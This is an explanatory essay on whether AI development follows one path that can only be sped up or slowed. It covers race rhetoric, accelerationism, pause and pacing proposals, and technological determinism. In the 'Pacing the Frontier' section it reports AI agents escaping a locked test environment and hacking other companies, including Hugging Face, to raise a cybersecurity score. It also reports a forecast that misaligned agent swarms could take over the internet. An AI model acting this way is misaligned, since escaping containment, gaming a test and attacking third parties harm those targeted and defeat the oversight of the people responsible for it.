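# Does AI development follow a single trajectory that can be accelerated or slowed?

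## What it means to say that AI has one trajectory

People who argue about artificial intelligence (AI) often say that one country is "ahead" and another "behind", or that governments should "speed up" or "slow down". This way of talking rests on an assumption, the single-trajectory claim, that AI development worldwide moves along one path, so actors can change its pace but not its direction. Direction means which capabilities or qualities of AI systems improve, and in what proportion. Pace means how fast they improve along a given direction, whatever the measure.

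People seldom say outright that AI has one trajectory, but ordinary reporting often assumes it. In the Associated Press report *As the world debates the risks of AI*, Chan and Castillo (2026) write that the United States has "outpaced" China, which is now "rapidly catching up". The White House named its AI plan "Winning the Race", and David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI czar, put the US "only six to nine months ahead", according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. People who want caution use the same vocabulary. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, told a US Senate hearing in 2023 that the most important thing to understand about AI was its speed, according to TIME (2023). In 2026 he wrote that the US lead over China limits how far democracies can slow down, a passage that opens Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*. Second Thoughts'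 *AI is Racing Forward* says that people usually frame AI progress as a single variable, its rate.

An AI model is the trained program at the core of a system such as a chatbot, and consists mostly of a very large set of numbers called parameters. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train it. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. The frontier is the most capable AI systems at a given time, on some stated measure. An open-weight model has trained parameters that its developer publishes for anyone to run or modify. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, has no settled definition; *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) uses the term for AI that can match or surpass human-level intelligence across a range of tasks.

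Researchers also assume a single trajectory in formal work. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development. The unsafe option paid more immediately and moved them through the race faster, but raised their chance of a setback if they won or tied. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes the case for racing, which it rejects, as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would prefer mutual restraint. In both set-ups, players choose a speed and a level of risk but cannot choose to build something else.

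### Four claims in one

The everyday picture bundles four claims together.

1. The one-scale claim: a single scale can rank AI systems by capability without losing much that matters.
2. The shared-direction claim: developers are improving the same things in roughly the same proportion.
3. The carry-along claim: when one developer advances, the others advance with it, and when it stops, they slow.
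4. The pace-only claim: actors can change how fast AI develops without changing what develops.

Any of these could be true without the others. Two laboratories might move in the same direction without either one's work advancing the other's. A developer might learn much from a rival's model and use what it learned for a different purpose. A scale can also measure progress well without determining its direction. Pupils who do well in one school subject tend to do well in the rest, so an average mark is informative, but a school can still stop teaching music.

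The pace-only claim also has a weak and a strong version, and people shift between them when they argue. The weak version is that the pace of development can change without changing its direction. The strong version is that people can change only the pace. A slowdown that affected some capabilities more than others would be a counterexample to the weak version, at least for that kind of slowdown. Refuting the strong version would require someone to redirect development deliberately.

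The word "race" also implies an end point. In the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, Sam Roggeveen objects that the metaphor suggests a finish line, a winner and a loser, and perhaps a decisive advantage for the winner. He quotes the writer Dan Wang, who sees no clear end point and prefers to talk of winning "the AI future", which includes spreading the technology through society. This is a fair objection to the word "race", but it doesn't refute the claim that AI has a single trajectory, because developers can be ahead of or behind one another on a path that has no end.

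### Path and pace

A little mathematics makes the difference between pace and direction exact. Give a system one coordinate for each capability, so that the state of the art at time *t* is a point:

x(t) = (x₁(t), x₂(t), …, xₙ(t))

Development then traces a curve through the space of such points. The philosopher Toby Ord considers a picture of this kind for civilisation as a whole, with dimensions such as technological capacity, coordination and wisdom. As Ord, in *Shaping humanity’s longterm trajectory*, remarks in a footnote, anyone who uses it has to decide whether two trajectories count as different when they follow the same path at different speeds. For the argument about AI, that is the distinction to keep. Two histories share a path if one is simply the other run on a different clock:

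x*(t) = x(s(t)), where s never runs backwards

Ord's own framework tracks one quantity, the value that humanity achieves at each moment, but his ways of re-timing a trajectory carry over directly:

- An advancement sets s(t) = t + δ. Developers reach every point on the curve δ years earlier. With a negative δ it becomes a delay.
- A speed-up sets s(t) = γt with γ above 1, which compresses the curve. At γ = 1.01, developers achieve in 100 years what would have taken them 101. With γ below 1 the curve stretches, and the result is a slow-down.

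A pause is also consistent with a single trajectory. The clock s stops for a while and then continues as before, so everything after the pause is delayed by the length of the pause.

Redirecting AI development takes it through points that are not on the original curve, which a change of speed alone cannot do. Ord's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (Forethought, 2024) describes redirecting as "changing where we are going, rather than just how soon we get there". The essay also gives a reason to think that redirecting has limits, since domains that do not advance may hold back those that do.

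If AI progress has only one dimension, the distinction between its direction and its pace disappears, because every change short of going backwards is a change of pace. Anyone who draws AI progress as one rising line therefore leaves only its steepness to argue about, often without noticing. Forecasters draw it this way for convenience. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* describes a model that ranks all current and future AIs by the effective compute needed to train them, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. Even Fisher and Severini, who criticize claims that AI's course is inevitable, sketch three possible worlds (stagnation, steady state, singularity) that differ only in how fast a single aggregate called technological development grows.

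### Two senses of "accelerate"

To accelerate can mean to go faster or to keep gaining speed. A single 1% speed-up is acceleration in the first sense, because the rate rises once and stays at the new level. Ord shows that if a further 1% speed-up arrives in every period, the speed-ups compound and the curve grows exponentially, and that if each speed-up also brings the later ones sooner, the curve rises toward infinity at a finite date.

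In AI, that last mechanism could be recursive self-improvement, where AI systems do a growing share of the work of building better AI systems. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) considers it plausible that progress up to 2030 slows or plateaus, continues at current rates, or accelerates dramatically, for example if AI begins to speed up AI research. Acceleration in this sense means that the rate of progress increases. A politician who wants to "accelerate AI" with cheaper electricity may only mean getting to the same place sooner. Someone can consistently favour the politician's kind of acceleration and fear the kind described in the report.

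Whether progress is speeding up depends on the units. If a model family's success rate on a benchmark goes from 50% to 60% to 70% in successive years, its progress is steady in percentage points. Measured as odds of success, the same results are 1, 1.5 and about 2.3, so the second gain is larger. Nothing in the test results makes either scale the true one. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, likewise warns that an IQ of 150 does not mean "50% smarter than average".

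A lag in months avoids this problem, because stretching or squeezing the scale does not alter the date on which someone first reached a given level. 80,000 Hours explains its figure as such a lag: across dozens of tests, China's best models score about as well as American models did six and a half months earlier. Changing what goes into the score would still alter the lag.

### Two developers, one question

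Suppose two developers, P and Q, are each scored on agentic coding (programming work that an AI system carries out over many steps with little supervision) and cost-efficiency (the useful work a system does per dollar). Both start at (50, 50). A year later, P has reached (80, 50) and Q has reached (60, 90). Which of them progressed faster?

P gained 30 points on coding and none on cost, while Q gained 10 on coding and 40 on cost. To compare their overall progress with one number, someone has to choose how much weight to give each measure.

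| Weight on agentic coding | Weight on cost-efficiency | P's gain | Q's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 27 | 13 |
| 2/3 | 1/3 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 9 | 31 |

The systems are the same in every row, but P progressed faster if coding gets more than two thirds of the weight, and Q progressed faster if it gets less.

Stating the gap in months does not settle which is ahead, because each is behind the other on one measure. If both improved steadily, P passed 60 on coding in the fourth month, so Q is eight months behind on coding. On cost-efficiency, P is still at the level where Q started, so P is twelve months behind.

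The weights matter only because neither developer beats the other on both measures. If Q had reached (85, 90), it would have ranked first under every positive weighting. The one-scale claim therefore rests on the empirical assumption that real AI systems mostly resemble this easier case, with capabilities rising together closely enough that any sensible weighting gives much the same ranking.

Something like the harder case occurs in practice. In October 2026 China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the performance gap between the two countries' top models at around 3 percent, "the lowest on record". That same autumn Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported a gap of up to nine months, with the leading American model at 65 points and the leading Chinese one at 47 on an index by the firm Artificial Analysis. New American models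 account for part of the larger gap, but Artificial Analysis had also just changed its method, and Chinese models did somewhat worse on the benchmarks it added. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) gives a range, placing open-weight models 3 to 12 months behind the frontier, "varying across capabilities".

### Which evidence bears on which claim

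Evidence for one of the four claims often turns up in support of another, so it helps to sort it.

The one-scale claim is a statistical one. If models that do well on one benchmark do well on nearly all of them, a capability index (one score per model, estimated from many benchmarks) loses little information. The *International AI Safety Report* calls present capabilities "jagged" because leading systems answer expert-level science questions but still make mistakes when counting objects in an image. This is evidence against a single scale, but it is not decisive, since a general tendency can have many exceptions. The statistics are also limited to abilities that someone has thought to test.

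Testing the claim that AI developers share a direction means looking at what they measure, fund and try to build. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the criticism that the US–China race began as a fiction, promoted almost entirely in the West, and that the actual race to AGI is between mostly American companies. Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, thinks China is pursuing a different advantage by offering cheaper and more accessible models to the developing world, which might bring as much influence as having the most powerful model. ПРАЙМ's *Китай обгоняет США в гонке ИИ за счет дешевых моделей, пишет Bloomberg* (2026) summarises the Bloomberg article that reports his view. Neither the criticism nor Remler's view proves that there is a separate direction, because a developer may sell cheap models while working towards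 the same frontier as everyone else. A shared direction could also result partly from competitors' own beliefs. Fisher and Severini argue that belief in AGI's inevitability pressures competitors to get there first, and that if AGI does become inevitable, this will largely be because enough powerful competitors believed it was.

Qian complains that people in the American debate lump AI's inputs (talent, electricity and data) together with its later commercial use and adoption, and treat them all as evidence about who leads at the frontier. China generates about twice as much electricity as the US, but power does not make up for missing chips. Figures like this measure resources and, on their own, provide little evidence for or against any of the four claims.

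Testing the carry-along claim requires estimating how far behind the follower would be without the leader. A steady six-month gap between two countries is not enough evidence, since two developers improving independently at the same rate would show the same gap. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* offers such an estimate. It puts Chinese developers six to seven months behind now, and 13 to 14 months behind if they could not benefit from American advances. The evidence for this estimate is thin, as the article partly concedes.

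Evidence on the pace-only claim has to come from the history of technology and from actual attempts to speed AI up or slow it down. A post on the blog of AI Impacts, a research group, casts doubt on the claim by arguing that the systems people build now shape the next ones, so a different start may lead to a different outcome. Its author would expect events to unfold quite differently if the first roughly human-level AI were an emulation of a human brain rather than a GPT-like system. If that is right, even a simple delay could change AI's direction by changing which kind of system reaches human level first. Testing the pace-only claim against a real slowdown would therefore require knowing both how much progress slowed and whether the mix of capabilities afterwards was the one that would have arrived anyway.

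## What accelerationists and decelerationists ask for

Accelerationists want AI development to go faster, or want governments to free it of restraints. Decelerationists want AI development, or some stated part of it, to go slower. Accelerationists often use the label themselves, and many add "e/acc", short for effective accelerationism, to their names on social media. "Decelerationist", usually shortened to "decel", is a word used mostly by opponents. Neither of the two main open letters discussed below, from 2023 and 2026, contains it.

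Opponents also use other labels, such as "Doomer Industrial Complex", which David Sacks uses to dismiss calls for more safety, according to The New York Times' *How AI risks are deepening divisions across Silicon Valley and Washington*. People who want slower AI development usually name the measure they favour instead of using such labels. A pause or moratorium halts a specified kind of AI work, for a set time or until a condition is met. Pacing limits the rate of capability gains so that safety work can keep up, without stopping development.

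The labels also describe individuals poorly. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, as a leading proponent of acceleration and quotes him saying "We may have to pace the rate of AI development". The camps' own texts are a better guide than the labels, because two people who both want "slower AI" may want to slow different things.

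### From Nick Land to the tech right

Accelerationism began as a theory about capitalism, before the present AI boom. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) describes its core belief as the idea that the only way out of the problems of capitalism, technology and modernity is to intensify their dynamics. The British philosopher Nick Land developed a bleak version at the University of Warwick in the 1990s. He saw capital and technology as a single self-reinforcing process that nobody steers and that would eventually leave humans behind. This is close to the most extreme form of the single-trajectory claim, since it implies that people can at most delay the outcome. Left-wing accelerationists rejected the idea that people cannot choose where the process leads. In a 2013 manifesto, Alex Williams and Nick Srnicek argued for turning capitalism's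 technology to other ends, and they distinguished mere speed from acceleration that also involves navigation.

Effective accelerationism appeared on social media in 2022. Its best-known founder is Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who posted as "Beff Jezos" until *Forbes* identified him in 2023. Verdon replaced Land's gloom with optimism and used thermodynamics to argue that life and intelligence spread by capturing more energy, and that civilisation should keep doing so. O'Neill and colleagues list the movement's main arguments: everything good comes from growth, free markets organise a technological society best, human wants are infinite, and intelligence and energy should feed each other without limit. They write as post-growth economists, who reject rising GDP as a goal for wealthy nations, and they worry more about blind faith in markets to guide technology than about faith in technology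 itself.

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen brought these ideas to a wider public in "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" (2023). *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) quotes his belief that "everything good is downstream of growth". He wants regulators to stand aside and let markets, which he calls "a discovery machine", reveal what is worth building. He therefore claims that markets should determine technology's direction, which is not quite the same as claiming that only one direction is possible.

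The "tech right" shares his dislike of regulation but has a national aim. Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* counts Sacks, Andreessen, his business partner Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman among its leading figures, and describes its goal as American dominance in a global race. Andreessen belongs to both groups, which makes them easy to confuse, but they would judge an equal slowdown by China and the United States differently. A nationalist would lose little, because America would keep its lead in capability, whereas an effective accelerationist would count the whole delay as a loss. A nationalist can even favor slower development. Steve Bannon, a former strategist to President Trump, wants to slow AI development at home and cut China off from American AI technology.

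### From a six-month pause to an indefinite moratorium

The demand for a six-month pause comes from the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter that more than 31,000 people signed. The signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop, immediately and for at least six months, the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, which was then OpenAI's best model. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors. If the laboratories did not act quickly, governments should impose a moratorium. (The laboratories did not pause.)

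The signatories left most AI work alone. A follow-up page, Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter* (2023), explains that the pause would not cover all research and development, or systems already on the market. About half of the letter is about something other than slowing down. The signatories wanted developers to turn their research towards making existing systems more accurate, interpretable and robust, among other qualities, and to spend the pause writing shared safety protocols for outside experts to audit. They also wanted developers to help policymakers "dramatically accelerate" the building of regulators, auditing and liability rules. In the terms of the previous section, they wanted to hold one coordinate still while others moved.

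Later demands are for a halt that lasts until certain conditions are met, or indefinitely, rather than for a fixed period. The Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence (2025) calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, or AI far beyond human ability, until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, told The Indian Express that regulation is not enough and that the world needs "an immediate, indefinite, international moratorium on frontier AI development".

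The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that has long warned about superintelligence, wants an international "off switch" that would let governments halt development. The campaign group PauseAI wants a treaty that stops the training of the most powerful general systems until people know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control.

An indefinite moratorium with an exit condition is still formally a pause. A permanent ban on superintelligence, which Senator Bernie Sanders proposes, would instead prohibit one kind of system, and other development could continue, even quickly. Sanders would combine the ban with a halt to the construction of new AI data centres and a pause on advanced development until a federal regulator exists, according to The New York Times.

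### Pacing the frontier

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its own AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked other companies, including the software platform Hugging Face, to score higher on a cybersecurity test. A week later employees of the leading AI laboratories published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories included Dario Amodei of Anthropic, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao (Fortune, 2026). *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces the text and a count of the 1,224 signatories. Of these, 546 were from Anthropic (close to 10% of its staff), 350 from OpenAI (3.3%) and 199 from Google (1.9%). The percentages are approximate because the staff totals come from LinkedIn.

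The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. This is their only request, and they do not ask anyone to slow down. They write that companies may be close to automating AI research, that capabilities might then grow faster than anyone can understand or control, and that competition keeps each company and country from slowing alone. The statement refers to "frontier-wide progress", which presupposes that the frontier has a pace of its own. But its target is narrower than AI in general, so a government could slow the use of AI to build better AI without slowing other AI work.

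In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, say the signatories of that request imply three claims: that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that doing so would bring serious risks, and that an option to slow it is a good way to deal with those risks. A reader could accept the second claim but doubt the third. Fist and Khan take the claims seriously but see substantial uncertainty, so they favour steps that would have few downsides if the fears prove overblown.

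Nate Soares of MIRI thinks the statement is too mild. He objects that a line like "that outcome is not guaranteed" would sound absurd coming from engineers who thought their bridge might well collapse. thezvi replies that the statement is deliberately vague so that people with very different estimates of the danger could sign it. The number of signatures is therefore good evidence that many insiders want the option of a slowdown, but poor evidence of how many want one now.

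Amodei (2026) went further on 12 September, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must improve the capabilities of AI models more slowly. First, he says that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems increasingly help to build their successors. Second, he fears that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents as misaligned as the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers. This forecast is the hardest part of his argument for outsiders to check.

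He proposes three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access, so that they can verify its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic commits to this step alone.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress". Some of this needs government help, including, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*, an exemption from antitrust law.
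3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. The New Indian Express describes four levels of possible agreement with China, rising from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause.

Amodei stresses that pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress. He hopes for "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability. (A follow-up essay adds principles for legislation.)

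The word "pace" can refer to capability gains or to safety work, and the extra time helps only if safety work slows less than capability gains do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that capability rises by 10 points a year, knowledge of how to keep AI safe rises by 4, and a dangerous level of capability is 20 points away. Developers reach that level in two years, with 8 more points of safety knowledge. If they halve the rate of capability gains while safety work continues as before, they reach it in four years, with 16 more points. If the slowdown also halves the rate of safety work, they reach it in four years with 8 more points, the same as without the slowdown.

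Pacing therefore achieves its purpose only if it changes the course of AI development rather than just delaying it. In 2023, Amodei thought a slowdown made little sense because safety research needed better models. The models of that time were too weak to deceive or to act coherently in the world, so he compared studying their alignment to trying to learn human psychology from experiments on bacteria. He thinks that current models, by contrast, offer "an almost endless gold mine of insight". A commenter whom thezvi quotes had the same change of mind. He used to think of slowing down as "slightly delaying a roller coaster", until he saw how much AI agents had sped up the best alignment researchers he knew. Neither man measures how fast safety research would move during a slowdown, and the case for pacing depends heavily on that rate.

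### Where one fast–slow axis fails

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain platform Ethereum, wanted a position between effective accelerationism and calls for central control. In his essay "My techno-optimism" (2023) he called it d/acc, where the d can stand for defensive, decentralised, democratic or differential. He would speed up technologies that make defence easier than attack, such as vaccines and secure software, and would prefer those that do not concentrate power. This resembles differential technological development, which means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. In a 2025 follow-up he also discussed a temporary, worldwide cut in available computing power as a last resort, so his position does not fit at one point on a scale from slower to faster.

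Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes mandatory outside testing of models trained with more than a set amount of compute. The tests would cover four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that presents unacceptable risks, much as aviation authorities can ground an unsafe aircraft. Amodei wants drug approval, by contrast, to move faster. Drug candidates typically take seven or eight years to pass through the regulatory pipeline, and he expects AI to produce many more candidates, and better ones. He wants regulators to set standards now for accepting computer predictions of toxicity and dosage, and to consider more flexible routes to accelerated approval. He also supports tax incentives that would slow layoffs. These views are compatible because they concern different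 things, namely the release of models, the approval of drugs and the effect of adoption on jobs.

Companies can release models more slowly without slowing development. A ChinaTalk article distinguishes limits on inputs, such as computing power or the use of AI in AI research, from a rule that companies hold finished models back for longer tests. It does not count a release delay as pacing, since capabilities inside the laboratory can keep growing at the old rate. Use of AI can also keep growing when development slows. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, points out that if companies stopped building anything more powerful tomorrow, people could still use today's chatbots and businesses could still find new uses for them.

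Some people want to slow AI development now so that it can go faster later. Venkatesh Rao's motto in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* (2026) is "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". Fist and Khan likewise think that, with the right preparation, capabilities might progress faster and spread more widely than they do today, with the risks under control. This position is still compatible with a single path, along which development moves more slowly for a while and faster afterwards.

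The table sets the main positions side by side.

| Position | What should change pace | Who should act | When, and for how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andreessen's manifesto (2023) | Technology in general, faster | Entrepreneurs and markets, with regulators out of the way | Now, without limit |
| Tech right | US development and deployment, faster | The US government, by not regulating | Now, to stay ahead of China |
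| Future of Life Institute letter (2023) | Training runs beyond GPT-4, halted | All laboratories, or governments if they fail to act | At once, for at least six months |
| Statement on Superintelligence (2025) | Development of superintelligence, halted | Not specified | Until there is scientific consensus and public support |
| Krueger | Frontier development, halted | States, through international agreement | At once, indefinitely |
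| Sanders | Advanced development and new data centres, halted | The US government | Until a regulator exists; the ban on superintelligence is permanent |
| "Pacing the Frontier" (2026) | Automated AI development, but only the means to slow it | The US government, within an international effort | Tools now, with any slowdown left for later |
| Amodei, September 2026 | Capability gains, slower | Companies, then democracies, then all major powers | Now, ideally gaining a year or two |
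| Amodei, policy essay | Release of risky models, slower; drug approval, faster | Regulators | Whenever outside tests find unacceptable risk |
| Buterin's d/acc | Defensive and decentralised technology, faster | Mainly the people who build and fund it | Now, without limit |

### Inevitability in three manifestos

Oldenburg and Papyshev tested how far such texts treat the future of AI as fixed. They chose one manifesto-like text for each of three groups: MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) for people who fear human extinction, Andreessen's manifesto for accelerationists, and the research philosophy (2022) of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) for critics of AI's present harms. They read each text for its vision of the future, its view of the social order, the role it gives to science and technology, and how much room it leaves for human choice.

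Oldenburg and Papyshev found that the groups share an assumption despite their disagreement. Each group presents one future as the default and its own proposal as the only remedy. MIRI expects catastrophe without a global off switch. Andreessen expects prosperity as long as nobody obstructs free markets. DAIR expects AI to entrench existing inequality unless communities organise against it and power changes hands. Oldenburg and Papyshev conclude that such stories narrow the choices policymakers consider.

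Three texts cannot represent three movements, and the two researchers partly acknowledge this by calling their analysis a snapshot. They also set out to examine how each group presents the future as inevitable, so it isn't surprising that they found inevitability in all three. A more basic problem is that someone who predicts disaster unless governments act believes that governments can change the outcome, which strict determinism denies.

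The study is better evidence of which choices each text offers. MIRI offers a nearly binary choice between stopping and continuing, which fits the view that AI development follows a single path that can be halted. DAIR's researchers dispute the direction. They want community needs, rather than market demand or technical possibility, to determine what people build, and they consider refusing to build something a legitimate outcome. A survey of AI debates that omits DAIR will therefore make the single-trajectory claim look more widely accepted than it is.

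Oldenburg and Papyshev also cite Bareis and Katzenbach's 2022 study of policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany. All four governments presented AI as inevitable, but their visions of what kind of AI they wanted differed enough to produce distinct paths of development.

### Objections to pacing

President Trump objects that a slower America would let China catch up. "Whoever wins AI, wins", he told reporters, according to TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*, and he has called the fear of an AI takeover a hoax. Amodei shares the worry about China and wants to restrict its access to advanced chips and stop its developers from training on American models' outputs without permission, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports. ChinaTalk argues that Chinese developers learn from American models, published ideas and proven shortcuts,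 so a slower America would give them less to follow. By its estimates, limits on American inputs would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it, and release delays might leave it intact. If this is right, Trump's objection rests on the assumption that the two countries advance independently.

The Chinese government has also objected, but for different reasons from Trump's. Amodei had written that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger". Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, replied that "fearmongering, confrontation and malicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance. In the remarks TechRadar quotes, he objects to hostility rather than to slower development itself.

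The New Indian Express finds a tension in Amodei's proposal, since he wants the United States to slow down and widen its lead at the same time. It cites a model of a two-player race from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, in which the outcome depends on the gap between the players, the winner's advantage, the cost of losing control of AI, and uncertainty about whether the prize exists. In one outcome, the leader pauses while the laggard sprints to overtake. In the model, this situation ends if the laggard comes to fear catastrophe more, but not if its chip supply is cut. The article therefore faults Amodei for giving three paragraphs to chips and one sentence to sharing incident data with Beijing. Like the models in the previous section, this one gives the players no choice of direction.

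Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, thinks an industry-wide slowdown is unnecessary because companies already have strong reasons to make their systems safe. He said Meta had delayed its Muse agent over safety concerns without demanding that its rivals do the same, according to The Indian Express. Similarly, Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia supplies most of the industry's chips, says companies should slow down if they believe their own systems are becoming uncontrollable, but he finds predictions of an AI apocalypse insufficiently grounded in science.

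Rodriguez grants that companies sometimes slow down on their own, and cites the weeks for which OpenAI paused its largest training run in 2026. But she argues that each week of restraint lets rivals win customers, investors and researchers. Since 2025, OpenAI's safety framework has allowed it to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. By her account, OpenAI also released its model Astra after outside testers told the company that they could not determine whether the model was safe. Her examples suggest that companies restrain themselves voluntarily only as long as doing so doesn't put them too far behind their rivals.

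Critics on both the left and the right accuse Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of commercial self-interest. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that heavy regulation would burden newcomers more than established companies such as Anthropic. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic is winning the race that Amodei wants to slow, and is preparing to sell shares to the public. Critics can also point to Amodei's promise that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

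A proposal can serve its author's interests and still be sound, and employees of several competing firms signed "Pacing the Frontier". The charge of self-interest matters more to the question of who should control the pace, on which the critics want opposite things. The American Conservative fears regulation that favours incumbents, while Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, complains that the plan has too little enforcement behind it. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but bank supervisors matter because the state can punish a bank, and evaluators invited into Anthropic have no such power. However, Amodei also calls on governments to require this access at every frontier company, and he describes regulation that covers all of them as the most effective method of pacing.

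Even a government willing to slow development would need a way to measure how fast AI is moving. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues that nobody can measure the frontier, though he still prefers "pacing" to "pause". Amodei's model for a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement is SALT, the Cold War arms talks between the United States and the Soviet Union. The New Indian Express objects that satellites could count missiles, but a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions. Limits on inputs such as computing power would be easier to check, but Amodei concedes that companies might find ways around them. A developer that gets more capability out of each chip could stay within its limit and still speed up.

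## Theory and history: does technology set its own direction?

The question of whether people can steer AI or only speed it up or slow it down is one case of an older question about technology. Technological determinism is the view that technology develops by its own logic and society adapts to it. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, distinguishes a strong form, in which technology dictates social change, from a weaker form, in which technology and society influence each other but technical momentum has more influence. The term covers two claims that people easily confuse, that machines shape society and that society does not shape machines. Only the second supports a single trajectory. Someone could expect AI to transform every workplace and still think that voters, investors and customers will decide what kind of AI does it.

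### The steam-mill after the hand-mill

The economist Heilbroner (1967) gave the classic defence of a fixed sequence in *Do Machines Make History?*. He held that technical progress follows "one and only one grand avenue of advance". In his view, a society cannot reach the age of the steam-mill before it has passed through the age of the hand-mill, or nuclear power before the age of electricity.

He offered three pieces of evidence. Inventors often make the same discovery at about the same time. Technology seldom leaps ahead, so nobody was trying to extract power from the atom in 1700. And many scientists would be willing to predict, in general terms, what technology will be able to do 25 or even 50 years ahead. He attributed these patterns to two constraints, knowledge and material skill. Hero of Alexandria built a small steam engine in antiquity, but an engine that does useful work needs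 large iron cylinders cast fairly accurately, and James Watt and Matthew Boulton still struggled to fit piston to cylinder in the eighteenth century. Many other industries also have to change their products before a new machine comes into practical use.

Heilbroner knew of no empirical studies on the question and claimed only that the idea deserved investigation. His constraints imply that some technologies must come before others, but not that development follows a single path. If technologies Y and Z both require X but not each other, X must come first. People can then develop Y and Z in either order, or develop only one of them. Heilbroner also quotes the sociologist S. C. Gilfillan, who counted 21 basically different means of flying and 20 or 30 ways to control birth. Heilbroner treats such clusters as a sign that inventions have common causes, but they equally suggest that a society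 that wants to fly can choose among many ways of doing it.

Heilbroner conceded much of this himself. French and English manufacturers independently introduced interchangeable parts, but the system did not become established in either country, for lack of government interest or market demand. It succeeded in the United States, which had government support, expensive labour and no guild tradition. He concluded that the general level of technology may follow a fixed sequence while society influences where people apply it, which leaves considerable room for steering.

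### Inventions made more than once

Simultaneous invention is the best-documented part of the determinist case. Ogburn and Thomas (1922), in *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, listed 148 inventions that several people had made independently at about the same time. They concluded that an invention is inevitable once its preconditions are in place, even though nobody can know it in advance. The sociologist Robert Merton went further in 1961, according to *Classics in Historiography of Science*, and proposed that all discoveries are in principle multiples, so a discovery made only once is the case that needs explaining. One of his examples was Henry Cavendish, who left many results unpublished that other scientists later discovered independently.

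Clancy objects in *How common is independent discovery?* that a list of examples cannot establish how common independent discovery is, because the examples were not drawn from a full survey of ideas. Brian Potter's *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* reports Clancy's tentative estimates of about 2 to 3% for simultaneous scientific discoveries and perhaps an 8% chance that someone will reinvent a given invention within the next decade. These seemingly low rates are hard to interpret because rivals have little reason to finish the same work once a result is published, so most of the duplicates that would have happened never do.

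*Is Science Inevitable?* (2025) looks for multiple discoveries in citation data from more than 40 million journal articles. It counts two papers as a multiple discovery when they independently displace the same older reference, meaning that later researchers cite the new work instead. By this measure, breakthroughs tend to come as multiples, which fits Merton's main argument. However, very large clusters occur more often than Merton's statistical model predicts, since that model (a Poisson distribution) would make them extremely rare. The measure may overcount, because two papers can make the same older work obsolete without making the same discovery.

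Even a complete record of multiple discoveries would not show that technology sets its own direction. Co-discoverers have usually read the same journals and learned the same methods, so their work doesn't show what would have happened under a different history. Their agreement is evidence that the next step was close given what they already knew, but not that they had to know it. Merton (1963) argues in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" when knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators turn their attention to the problem, which may happen because of social needs. On this account, a society that directs attention elsewhere changes which discoveries are inevitable.

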